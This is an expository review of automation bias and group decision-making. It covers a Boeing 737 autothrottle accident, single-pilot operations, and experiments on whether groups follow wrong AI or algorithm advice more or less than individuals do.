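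The Board blamed both the faulty altimeter and the crew's failure to monitor the speed. Dekker put more weight on the design and the manuals, and argued that people are bad at noticing when something fails to happen, such as a plane's speed not levelling off. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) reports later allegations that the Board had played down the design faults. The Board replied that it had weighed all parties' comments independently.

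Boeing had looked at two similar cases in 2004 and decided that they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots would get enough warning to step in. This judgment had some basis, since Boeing received 12 reports between 1999 and 2008 of a false height triggering the same throttle mode, and the crews presumably recovered. Accident statistics leave out such recoveries. But Boeing's decision is also an example of Sagan's overcompensation, because the pilots' role as a backup made the fault seem less urgent to fix.

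### What happens with only one pilot

Two-pilot crews did better than single pilots in the NASA simulator study, but some of their advantage had little to do with catching errors. In one scenario, a fault in the rudder controls made the plane physically hard to handle, so a second pair of hands helped. Werfelman also says that crews benefit from two pilots' combined experience, such as knowing about a suitable airport nearby.

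European regulators have considered letting one of the two pilots on board rest during the cruise, and letting a single pilot do the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research that included Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025). EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that one pilot is as safe as two, as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

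That is weaker than showing that one pilot is less safe, but it is a reasonable basis for keeping two, since the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to remove a safeguard. Besides the lack of cross-checking, AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists fatigue, drowsiness and the possibility that the only pilot becomes incapacitated. A second pilot who never noticed an error would still be extremely valuable if the first one collapsed.

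Pilots' unions, whose members' jobs are at stake, have used these findings to argue for keeping two pilots on every flight deck. IFALPA, an international pilots' federation, doubts that the risks of flying with one pilot can ever be reduced to a tolerable level.

*Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical*, from the American pilots' union ALPA, cites five real incidents. In one, a United Airlines captain fell ill in January 2023 and the first officer landed in Honolulu. The others involve a near-collision, an engine fire, failed instruments and the loss of both engines after a bird strike. These are good reasons to want a second pilot, but none involves one pilot stopping the other from following a computer's wrong advice.

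### Effort, rank and shared misunderstandings

Callouts and checklists ought to reduce loafing because they make each pilot's checks audible. The Berlin experiments suggest that people check more when they expect individual feedback. In a cockpit, however, usually only the other pilot can give that feedback, and pilots rarely give it.

Telling pilots to try harder is unlikely to work. Jarvis points out that British guidance tells pilots to monitor their instruments as closely with the autopilot on as when flying by hand. The pilots in his eye-tracking study didn't do this, and he thinks nobody can keep forcing themselves to look at an instrument that almost never shows anything useful. Giving the two pilots different instruments to watch may be more realistic, but then only one person would check each instrument closely.

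Deference to rank seems easier to reduce with better procedures. Dismukes and Berman suggest requiring specific callouts, such as "twenty knots fast", before an approach gets bad enough to abandon. A junior pilot may find it easier to report a number than to tell the captain that his approach is unacceptable. On the 60 flights, no monitoring pilot gave this kind of detail about a poor approach, but the airlines didn't require it.

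The NTSB proposed that flying pilots make deliberate mistakes in simulator training, so that monitoring pilots get realistic practice at challenging them. It admitted that this might teach bad habits but thought the benefits were greater. Asking the monitoring pilots afterwards what they had noticed would also help distinguish those who missed an error from those who noticed it but kept quiet.

Procedures help least when both pilots share a misunderstanding. Learning about automation bias didn't noticeably help Skitka's students spot problems the computer had failed to announce. The Turkish Airlines pilots had a similar difficulty because they got no message that the throttle had stopped protecting their speed. Another callout would have helped only if one of them had known what was missing.

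The Board therefore recommended technical changes as well as better training. It asked Boeing and the regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning, and it wanted regulators to ensure that false heights no longer affected the throttle this way. Dekker objected to advice that pilots should distrust the automation and watch it more closely, because a single faulty sensor could still cause the same accident. The plane's second altimeter measured the correct height throughout the approach, but the automatic throttle on 737s of that generation built before 2005 didn't compare the two readings.

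## What research on group judgement predicts about shared advice

A screening panel or a hiring committee can discuss a computer's advice before acting on it, while a pilot may have only seconds to object to a computer's mistake. Psychologists were studying how groups combine opinions into one answer long before AI advisers existed, and their findings support two opposite predictions. Groups may follow wrong advice more often than individuals do, because discussion tends to strengthen whatever most members already think. Or they may follow it less often, because people who have worked out an answer together tend to discount outside advice.

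### From several opinions to one answer

A social decision scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each final group answer for each way the members' opinions can be split at the start. It describes the result of the discussion, so a group can follow a "majority wins" scheme without taking a vote.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, used four of these schemes to work out when groups are more biased than individuals. The table shows the chance, under each scheme, that a group of three people who have received wrong advice from an aid will accept it.

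| Members who accept the advice at first | Majority wins | Proportionality | Equiprobability | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 0% | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Two | 100% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Majority wins" has the most evidence behind it. Groups settle many questions without a provable answer, including jury verdicts, by this rule or something close to it. Under equiprobability, every answer with at least one supporter is equally likely to win, which might happen if the members care more about getting along than about the question. Under proportionality, the group decides as if it were adopting the opinion of a randomly chosen member. Kerr and colleagues knew of no real groups that work exactly this way, but the rule is a useful baseline because a group that followed it would err exactly as often as an individual.

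### When a majority makes errors more common

Let p be the chance that a member accepts a piece of wrong advice, and suppose that the three members form their first opinions independently. All three accept it with probability p³. Exactly two accept it with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the person who objects. If the majority wins, the group therefore accepts the wrong advice with probability

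p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Suppose three people each err independently with probability p and decide by majority vote. The group errs with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216 when p is 0.3 and 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784 when p is 0.7. The group's error rate minus the individual's is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), so the group errs less often than one person when p is below 0.5 and more often when p is above 0.5. The difference grows with group size. With 11 members, the group's error rate is about 0.08 when p is 0.3 and 0.92 when p is 0.7.

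A high p is plausible. When inexperienced radiologists saw a wrong suggested rating for a mammogram, they gave a wrong rating themselves about 80 percent of the time. If three of them decided by majority vote, and all their wrong ratings matched the suggestion, the group would be wrong about 90 percent of the time.

A low average p can also be misleading. In the earlier example where one wrong message in ten was very plausible, one person would accept 100 of 1,000 wrong messages, 18 of them obvious and 82 plausible. The formula applies to each kind of message separately, so a three-person majority would accept about one obvious error and 91 plausible ones. Putting the average of 0.1 into the formula would give a total of only 28. The discussion would remove nearly all the obvious errors but make the plausible ones slightly more likely to get through.

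Kerr and colleagues also reviewed fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups on 15 kinds of bias. Groups were more biased in some and less in others. Greater bias in groups was the most common result, but not by enough to count as a general rule, and seven of the 15 biases had only one study each.

Decision schemes can explain some of this inconsistency. Suppose an irrelevant fact makes individual jurors 10 percentage points more likely to convict. If the evidence is balanced, the fact might raise their conviction rate from 45 to 55 percent, and under majority rule the gap for three-person juries would be 15 points. If the evidence is weak and the fact raises the rate from 5 to 15 percent, the gap for juries would be only about 5 points. An experiment with balanced evidence would therefore show that groups amplify bias, and one with weak evidence would show that they reduce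 it, even though individual bias and the decision rule are the same in both.

The same could happen in studies of AI advice that compare how often people err when given wrong advice and when given none. Groups might seem to resist the AI on easy questions and to be misled by it on difficult ones, even if discussion works the same way in both cases.

Simulated juries have both amplified and reduced the biases of individual jurors. In a 1990 experiment by MacCoun, a defendant's looks changed the conviction rate by 12 points among individual jurors and by 18 points among four-person juries. In a 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller, jurors thought a defendant guiltier if his lawyer was obnoxious than if the prosecutor was, but this bias disappeared after they discussed the case. Kaplan attributed this to juries talking mostly about the evidence, which dilutes personal biases. Kerr and colleagues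 point out that majority rule predicts the same result without anyone reasoning better, because the evidence in both versions of the trial pointed fairly clearly one way.

Information can also change which side wins an argument. Among the evenly split juries in MacCoun's experiment, all four acquitted the attractive defendant, but only three of ten acquitted the unattractive one. These numbers are tiny, but an aid could plausibly have a similar effect by giving its supporters evidence to cite. Suppose that whenever two people disagree about the advice, the one who sides with the aid wins. Both must then object to stop the aid, so the pair accepts more wrong advice than one person would alone. If p, each person's independent chance of accepting wrong advice, is 0.3, the pair accepts 51 percent of it.

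### When one person can prove the advice wrong

Under "truth wins", the group accepts wrong advice only if every member does. For three people the probability is p³, or 0.027 when p is 0.3 and 0.343 when p is 0.7. The group therefore does better than an individual even when most people accept the wrong advice. This is the engineers' formula for independent checkers, applied to a group discussion.

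It is also much more demanding than it sounds. Kerr and colleagues give four conditions, which they take from the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis:

- The members agree on how to judge whether an answer is correct.
- The group has enough information to find the correct answer.
- Members who didn't find the answer can recognise it when somebody presents it.
- Whoever has the answer is able and willing to demonstrate it, and has time to do so.

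A false message about a gauge meets all four conditions if the team is not rushed, because the person who noticed the error can point to the needle. A wrong prediction that a defendant will reoffend fails the second condition, because nothing in the defendant's profile can prove it wrong. In that case, the group will probably adopt the majority's view.

"Correct" here means whatever the group finds convincing, which is sometimes the wrong answer. Kerr and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment on the conjunction error, which is thinking that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Four-person groups in which three members started with the right answer still gave the wrong one 58 percent of the time. Even when all four members started with the right answer, 37 percent of groups ended up wrong, although there were only 16 such groups. A group might likewise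 accept an AI's wrong answer if the AI explains it fluently and the member who is right can't say why.

A team may not find the answer to a problem even when that answer can be proved correct. In *Silence is Golden*, Charness, Cooper and Grossman (2015) gave teams and individuals difficult logic puzzles, and individuals did as well as teams or better on every measure. This goes against most earlier findings in economics. One possible reason is that talking distracts people from a hard problem, which would matter for a team trying to find a subtle mistake in an AI's reasoning.

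### Groups that discount outside advice

Advice can influence a group through its members' opinions. But a group may also treat an adviser as an outsider, and pairs seem to listen to outsiders less than individuals do.

Minson and Mueller (2012) tested this with numerical estimates in *The Cost of Collaboration*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, 252 people estimated nine quantities about American geography, population and business, either alone or in pairs. They then saw estimates from another person or pair and could revise their own. In each of the two rounds, they started with a $30 bonus and lost $1 for each percentage point their estimate was off.

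The weight people give to advice is how far they move towards it, as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If somebody first says 40 percent, hears 60 percent and changes to 45 percent, the weight is 25 percent. Individuals gave the advice an average weight of 32.3 percent, and pairs gave it 19.5 percent, partly because pairs were more confident in their own estimates. Pairs' first estimates were slightly more accurate than individuals', but this advantage was gone after everyone had revised their answers.

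Other psychologists objected that pairs ought to give advice less weight. If everyone is equally good at estimating, a person who hears one other opinion should give it half the weight. A pair's estimate already combines two opinions, so a third opinion should get only one-third of the weight. By this standard, both individuals and pairs gave advice too little weight, but pairs were no worse.

Minson and Mueller replied that a pair's estimate doesn't amount to two independent opinions, because the partners influence each other as they talk. The pairs' estimates were less accurate than the average of two estimates made separately. Pairs would have been most accurate if they had given a single outsider's estimate about 53 percent of the weight.

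The critics then ran three experiments with about 800 students, and the results support part of each argument. Pairs again gave advice less weight than individuals did, about two thirds as much, as the critics' standard predicts. But they did so whether or not their own estimates were better than an individual's. Writing down separate estimates before talking made pairs' joint estimates more accurate, but these pairs gave advice about the same weight as pairs who started talking straight away. People apparently assume that pairs make better estimates than individuals and don't notice when this isn't true.

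The experiments tested only pairs, but if larger groups follow the same pattern, a group of n people would give one adviser 2/(n + 1) times the weight that an individual does. If an individual gives the adviser 30 percent weight, a pair would give 20 percent and a group of five would give 10 percent.

Discounting advice protects a group from bad advice but also reduces how much it benefits from good advice. Minson found that pairs were no better than individuals at judging whether their own estimate or the adviser's was more accurate, which suggests that groups don't discount mainly the bad advice. With an aid that is usually right, such a group would avoid a few errors but reject a lot of useful help.

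### What discussion does without an adviser

Recent experiments suggest that discussion doesn't simply amplify the majority's opinion. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had 250 students judge in groups of five whether political and general-knowledge statements were true. Some groups only voted, while others could first chat online for up to three minutes. Burdea and Woon classified the statements by how often students had been right about them beforehand.

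| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Group decisions correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, after chat | Group decisions correct, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Without chat, the results are very close to what the majority formula predicts. The formula predicts that the majority of a group of five will be right 92 percent of the time if each person is right 77 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the time if each is right 33 percent of the time.

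Chatting doubled the groups' accuracy on hard statements but reduced it on easy ones, even though individual votes on the easy ones became slightly more accurate. Burdea and Woon suggest that discussion may spread doubt. Another likely reason is that the members' votes were no longer independent. After a chat, 65 to 70 percent of votes were unanimous, compared with 15 to 20 percent without one. If all five people vote the same way, the group is right about as often as any one of its members.

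Whether the discussion helped therefore depends on what the groups are compared with. At every level of difficulty, groups that chatted were right more often than a single student voting without a chat. On easy statements, however, they did worse than five students who never spoke to each other.

An experiment on misinformation had a similar result. Students judged whether social media posts were true, either alone or after discussing them in threes. The groups recognised 89.5 percent of the false posts, compared with 82.1 percent for individuals, and were no more likely to reject true ones. But the majority opinion of three students who had worked alone was just as accurate as a group discussion. The students were right about most posts even without discussion, so the experiment can't show whether discussion would correct a group whose members mostly believe a false claim.

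### If the adviser is an AI

These findings lead to different predictions about groups that receive AI advice. The table compares a group with one person who receives advice from the same AI.

| What happens in the group | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| The majority wins, and most members follow the AI either way | Accepts its advice more often | Accepts its advice more often |
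| The majority wins, and most members can tell good advice from bad | Accepts it less often | Accepts it more often |
| A member who is right can prove it | Accepts it less often | Accepts it more often |
| The group discounts outsiders | Accepts it less often | Accepts it less often |

An experiment that included only wrong advice couldn't distinguish a group that reasons well from one that ignores the AI, because both would accept less of the advice.

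The predictions may also apply to different situations. In the experiments on discounting, people had already settled on an estimate before they received advice from others who knew no more than they did. A panel that sees the AI's answer before discussing a case has no joint answer to defend. The AI may have influenced every member's first opinion, and if it has persuaded most of them, majority rule will make the problem worse. People may also give an AI's advice more or less weight than a stranger's because they think the AI knows much more or much less.

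## Do groups follow AI advice more or less than individuals do?

Two experiments compared how often individuals and groups followed the same computer advice. Groups accepted more wrong advice than people working alone in one experiment, but were misled by it less often in the other. The experiments used different tasks, groups and definitions of overreliance, so both results may be right.

### Predicting reoffending in a chatroom

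Chiang and colleagues made the first detailed comparison in 2023. Their aid was COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. Because COMPAS is not a language model, the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat today's AI systems.

The participants were 326 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first practised on eight defendants, learning after each prediction what the defendant had done. The program was right about five of the eight, so participants could see that it made mistakes. They then judged six more defendants without feedback, for a bonus of 40 cents per correct prediction. Ninety-three people worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, 49 with three members and 43 with two, and each group had to agree on an answer before moving on.

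| | Working alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted its wrong predictions | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected its correct predictions | 37% | 24% |
| Final answers that were correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy isn't. Groups showed more overreliance and less underreliance, so they seem to have followed the program more whether it was right or wrong.

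Groups and individuals were about equally accurate because the program was right about only 56.7 percent of the defendants in the pool. For every 100 defendants, groups accepted about seven more correct predictions than individuals did, but also six or seven more wrong ones, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out. If the program had been right 90 percent of the time and the groups had behaved the same way, they would have made about ten more correct decisions per 100 than individuals.

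The figures also overstate the program's influence, because people sometimes make the same mistakes as the program on their own. In a pilot study, people judged the same 30 profiles with no advice. They were right 47.5 percent of the time and agreed with the program 42.3 percent of the time. These rates imply that they made the same mistake on about 44 percent of the profiles the program got wrong, and agreed with it on about 41 percent of those it got right.

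Compared with that baseline, wrong advice moved individuals by about nine percentage points (from 44 to 53) and correct advice moved them by about 22 (from 41 to 63), so they were somewhat selective. Groups ended up much further from the baseline in both cases. But no groups worked without the program, so we don't know how much of the extra difference came from the advice and how much from talking to each other.

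### How the program settled arguments

Judging by the chat logs, the program seems to have gained influence partly by setting the starting point for discussion. The first message in every chatroom came from a "risk analysis bot" that posted the prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some members later repeated the prediction to make sure nobody had forgotten it.

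The program also served as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member thought that a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he wouldn't. The third member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then agreed to go along with whatever the others thought. None of them had given a reason to believe the program was right about this man.

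Groups could also reject the advice when somebody had a definite objection. In another chat, one member leaned towards the program's prediction that a defendant would reoffend. A second member pointed out that this was only the defendant's second offence and that he had committed the first as a juvenile, and the others gave way. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups follow the program when members hold weak and differing opinions, but reject it when one member strongly disagrees. They also found that groups that correctly overruled the program were more confident than individuals who did the same, which fits this conjecture.

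Research on consumers offers some support for the tiebreaker idea. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies in which people were less averse to an algorithm's recommendations when choosing jointly with somebody else than when choosing alone. This seems to be because people deciding together want a neutral adviser, and the effect was stronger when the partners had different goals. But these studies were about choosing an adviser, and they don't show that people keep following one when it is wrong.

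Groups relied on COMPAS more than individuals did, and the program is known to overstate the risk of Black defendants, but this heavier use did not make groups' errors less fair on the measures that Chiang and colleagues used. Individuals correctly judged 48 percent of Black defendants and 62 percent of White defendants, while groups correctly judged 57 and 59 percent.

### Does majority rule explain the result?

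The simplest explanation would be that discussion just strengthened the majority. Individuals accepted wrong predictions slightly more than half the time, and majority rule pushes anything above half further up. But it doesn't push it far enough. With p = 0.53, the formula for a three-person majority gives

0.53³ + 3 × 0.53² × 0.47 = 0.545,

and the groups accepted 0.68. Because the 0.53 is itself an estimate from 93 people, the gap is less certain than it looks. It would arise by chance about one time in 25.

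The formula assumes that people are equally likely to accept every wrong prediction, which is surely false but doesn't matter much. The mix of cases most favourable to the majority explanation is one where people never accept some of the wrong predictions and accept each of the others 75 percent of the time. Even then, a three-person majority would accept only about 60 percent of the wrong predictions overall.

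Real committees also tend to change the result less than the formula for independent voters predicts. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, combined the votes of people who had worked separately. Those without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time on average. A majority vote raised this to 70.5 percent, while the formula predicted 75.6 percent.

A more serious problem is that nearly half of Chiang and colleagues' groups were pairs, and a pair that disagrees has no majority. Suppose the trios followed the majority and the pairs followed the program whenever their two members disagreed. A pair would reject a wrong prediction only if both members rejected it, so it would accept one with probability 1 − 0.47² = 0.78. Averaging over the 49 trios and 43 pairs gives the last row of this table.

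| | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 53% | 63% |
| Groups, as observed | 68% | 76% |
| Groups, if all were trios and the majority won | 54% | 69% |
| Groups, if trios followed the majority and split pairs followed the program | 65% | 77% |

The last row is very close to what the groups did, for both wrong and correct predictions. This doesn't prove that the groups decided that way. The trio that argued about the car thief also used the program as a tiebreaker, and some pairs must have settled their disagreements by argument. If the explanation is right, pairs should have followed the program considerably more often than trios, which anyone with the data could check. If they didn't, something else influenced the groups, such as the bot's announcement at the top of every chat.

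Before the experiment, Chiang and colleagues measured how much each participant's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. They did this by having each participant judge eight defendants who were otherwise nearly identical. They called a group cognitively diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposing directions. The 13 diverse groups agreed with the program 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other 79 groups.

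Under this definition, a pair can count as diverse much more easily than a trio, because all three pairings in a trio have to clash. If people's leanings pointed in random directions, half of all pairs would qualify but only one trio in 16. So the diverse groups were probably mostly pairs whose members often disagreed. Such pairs should have needed a tiebreaker most, yet the diverse groups followed the program no more than individuals did.

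Chiang and colleagues warn against reading too much into results from only 13 groups. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate than the others. When two defendants differed only in race, the diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as much less likely to reoffend, while the other groups rated the two about the same.

The comparison between groups and individuals also has weaknesses. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 were meant to be in a group but worked alone because no group formed within five minutes. Some trios became pairs because a member dropped out or stopped responding. Either change could have made the people in the two conditions slightly different, although both conditions did about equally well on the practice cases. The participants were also anonymous amateurs who would never meet again, so they might have been less willing to argue than members of a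 parole board would be.

### Solving puzzles in the same room

One experiment suggests the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave master's students 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles. Twenty-two students worked alone, and the rest worked in teams of four. The paper reports six teams, but its statistics fit seven.

The advice came from a simulated chatbot with scripted answers and explanations. It was right about 13 puzzles and wrong about six. Its first nine answers were all correct, to build trust, and the mistakes came in the second half.

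Everyone first had a minute to answer each puzzle privately. People working alone then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to make a final choice. The "AI-first" teams also saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. The "group-first" teams spent a minute agreeing on their own answer, then saw the chatbot's and had a minute to reconsider.

| | Private answers, combined | After discussion, before advice | Final answer |
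|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | – | – | 69.1% |
| AI-first teams | 57.9% | – | 78.9% |
| Group-first teams | 50.0% | 57.9% | 75.0% |

The chatbot alone scored 68.4 percent, so the individuals were about as accurate as the chatbot and the teams were somewhat more accurate. The teams' lead over the individuals could be due to chance, even if every puzzle is counted as separate evidence.

The teams' final scores are also about what four people could have achieved by majority vote without meeting. If each person is right 69 percent of the time, their errors are unrelated, and a coin toss settles ties, the vote would be right about 77 percent of the time. Four people who had seen the same chatbot's wrong answers would do a little worse, so discussion may have helped, but not by much.

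Natali and colleagues conclude that groups rely less on AI, mainly because their teams had significantly less automation bias than the individuals. They define automation bias narrowly, as starting with the right answer and switching to a wrong one after wrong advice. They found no significant difference in the opposite error, sticking with a wrong answer after correct advice. This combination would be ideal, since teams would resist bad advice more often and still benefit as much from good advice.

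This conclusion calls for caution because it rests on few cases. The chatbot was wrong only six times per team, and a team could count as misled only on puzzles it had first answered correctly. If teams had done so on about half of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, there were only about 20 chances to be misled across all the teams.

The other reason is that a team's right answer is less often a lucky guess than one person's, because it combines several people's views. Someone who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and will sensibly drop the guess when a chatbot explains a different answer. The measure counts dropping a right guess as automation bias. Teams could therefore score better on this measure even if discussion didn't help them resist the chatbot.

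Trust in AI rose both among students who worked alone and among those in teams. It ended up higher among the team members, even though they had apparently relied on AI less.

### Talking before or after the advice

Teams that discussed the puzzle before seeing the chatbot's advice were somewhat less likely to be misled by wrong advice, but also more likely to stick to a wrong answer after correct advice. They seem to have treated the chatbot as an outsider whose opinion came too late, much as pairs in the estimation experiments discounted advice from strangers.

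Neither order was clearly better for accuracy. The AI-first teams finished about four percentage points ahead of the group-first teams. Three more correct answers from the group-first teams would have closed that gap, and the AI-first teams had already been eight points ahead before anyone saw advice.

Natali and colleagues conjecture that teams that talk first become attached to their joint answer and disregard the AI's advice. They also point out that these teams had only one minute to consider the advice, half as long as the other teams. Either could explain the result, and a fair test would give both kinds of team the same time with the chatbot.

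The two kinds of team also had different baselines. For the group-first teams, the baseline was the first answer they agreed on after talking. The AI-first teams never discussed a puzzle without advice, so Natali and colleagues calculated their baseline by combining the members' private answers. An AI-first team might therefore have dropped a right answer because of a persuasive teammate, but the change would still have counted as the chatbot's influence.

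We can at least separate the effects of discussion and advice in the group-first teams. Across all their puzzles, discussion cut errors from 38 to 32, and the chatbot's advice then cut them to 19. The advice therefore removed about twice as many errors as discussion did, although Natali and colleagues write that deliberation with peers seems to be the most powerful boost to performance. Part of the reason for the difference may be that discussion had already dealt with the easier mistakes or had too little time to deal with the harder ones.

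### Peers, chatbots or both

Several other studies have looked at groups and AI, but most of them ask a slightly different question.

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) compares advice from peers with advice from a chatbot. In the experiment, nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each executive saw a chart of recent prices and made a private forecast for one month ahead. Half then talked to their peers and half consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast.

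The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. The executives who talked to each other became more cautious and more accurate. According to the researchers, quoted in the newsletter ARPU, people in a discussion often discover that others expect something different, which moderates extreme views.

All of these forecasts were about one share in one month, so the accuracy result depends on a single outcome. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The shift towards optimism is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the market did. But no executives discussed ChatGPT's answers with their peers, so we can't tell whether a group would have moderated the optimism in those answers or adopted it.

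In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied how well people understand an AI system, which they must do to spot its mistakes. The researchers gave 43 people with no technical background printed explanations of an Austrian program that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. Twelve people worked alone and the other 31 worked in eight groups. Participants answered four questions about how the program would treat a fictional job-seeker and decided whether an employment agency should use the program.

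People working alone answered about 3.2 of the four questions correctly on average, and people in groups about 2.2. Several people who worked alone calculated the job-seeker's exact score, while every group guessed. Group members sometimes lost their train of thought or left the math to someone else. Groups had advantages too, because members explained things to each other and argued about whether the program was fair, and people working alone said they missed this.

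The comparison isn't a fair test of groups, and Schmude and colleagues didn't intend it as one. Eleven of the 12 people working alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups. The people working alone also had 20 minutes for the questions, while the groups had 15. Results varied widely between groups. In one group of five job trainers and their colleagues, who knew each other well, every member got all four questions right. In two groups of mostly job-seekers, members found the explanations hard and gave up.

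*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, has the design closest to what is needed to answer this question. In it, 791 professionals worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. According to The Decoder's *AI users can match two person team performance study suggests*, pairs with AI did not score significantly higher on average than individuals with AI, but they produced the most solutions in the top tenth for quality.

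This suggests that a second person adds less once AI is available, except perhaps to the very best work. It doesn't show whether groups or individuals follow wrong advice more, because a product idea can't be wrong in the way a gauge reading can.

In the quiz study *AI, Take the Wheel*, wrong advice from language models seldom misled teams. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7 percent of the time, although this figure includes questions where the AI was right and couldn't have misled them. The rate rose above 10 percent when the AIs they consulted agreed on the same wrong answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. Here again, a wrong opinion seems to have become more persuasive because a second one matched it, and it made little difference that the second came from a machine.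 But the study had no individuals to compare the teams with.

### Why the results differ

| | Reoffending | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Could a member prove the advice wrong? | No | Often |
| Group size | Two or three | Four |
| Where they talked | Anonymous chatroom | Same room |
| Private answer before the advice? | No | Yes |
| Accuracy of the advice | 57% | 68% |
| What counted as overreliance | Any match with wrong advice | Switching from right to wrong |

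Any explanation of the conflict is partly conjecture, because these experiments differ in so many ways and none of them changed one feature while keeping the others fixed.

The results most plausibly differ because people could check the advice in some studies but not in others. A student who has solved a puzzle can prove the chatbot wrong, whereas a group judging a defendant can run out of arguments and need another way to reach a decision. This also fits the quiz teams, where one member may know the answer. But it can't be the full explanation, because the puzzle teams' errors fell by only 16 percent when they talked without advice. In a one-minute discussion, either no member had the right answer or the member who did often failed to convince the rest.

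Having people answer privately first may matter almost as much. In the puzzle experiment, every team member had already chosen an answer, so any disagreement with the chatbot was likely to come out. In the chatroom, the program gave its advice before anyone had formed a view. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that individuals are less likely to accept wrong advice if they decide for themselves first. This could explain why the two experiments had different results, but not why the puzzle teams were misled less than the students working alone, who also answered first.

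The effect of group size is harder to predict. When a pair disagrees, neither side has a majority, so the aid would have more influence as a tiebreaker, but teams of four can split evenly too. In a field experiment in child protection, also called *Better Together?* (2025), larger teams seemed to gain more from an algorithm's help, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the teams had four to six workers, and the experiment did not include individuals working alone.

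The chatroom may also have encouraged people to give in. Typing out an argument with a stranger takes effort, and the reward for being right was 40 cents. The group couldn't continue until everyone agreed, and accepting the program's answer was the quickest way to reach agreement. Students sitting together could object in a few words, but might also have found disagreeing more awkward. No experiment here compared typed with spoken discussion.

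Some of the conflict may come from different definitions of overreliance. Chiang and colleagues had no record of participants' private first answers to these cases, so they had to use the broad measure. If they had counted only switches from right to wrong, groups might have looked better or worse.

Groups' tendency to follow an aid more can help or hurt, depending on how accurate the aid is. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), one person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks ties, a role the AI had in the chatroom. Across ten datasets, this second person rejected wrong AI answers 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received the AI's answer as ordinary advice. The tiebreaker arrangement was still more accurate overall, because the AI was right 77 percent of the time and people who had already made up their minds rarely accepted correct advice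 that contradicted them.

How groups respond to AI advice matters more now that individuals accept so much of what chatbots tell them. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people answered reasoning and knowledge questions with a chatbot's help. They followed its correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. If groups of three simply went with the majority, they would accept about 89 percent of the wrong advice. If one member who saw the mistake could always convince the others, they would accept about 51 percent. These predictions are far enough apart that even a fairly small experiment giving individuals and groups the same questions could show which is closer.

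## Can the way a group is run improve its use of AI advice?

An organisation that already has several people reviewing an AI's advice can try to improve how they use it by showing them a second opinion, having someone argue against the advice, collecting their answers separately, or using a facilitator to run the discussion. Researchers have tested all of these, often with a language model in the new role, but only some of the experiments included an AI that gave wrong advice. The others measured whether members share what they know or reach agreement, and a group can get better at both while still following wrong advice.

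### Showing a second opinion

The easiest way to use a second person is to show the decision-maker that person's judgment, without any discussion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?*, with three experiments where people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave an answer for each review and was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw the answer of another person, who had judged the reviews without the AI's help.

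Second opinions made people follow the AI less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When the second opinions came from people who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by six. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so over 20 reviews the average participant avoided about 0.6 errors where the AI was wrong and made about 0.9 new ones where it was right. Accuracy didn't change significantly. If both effects stayed the same size, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time.

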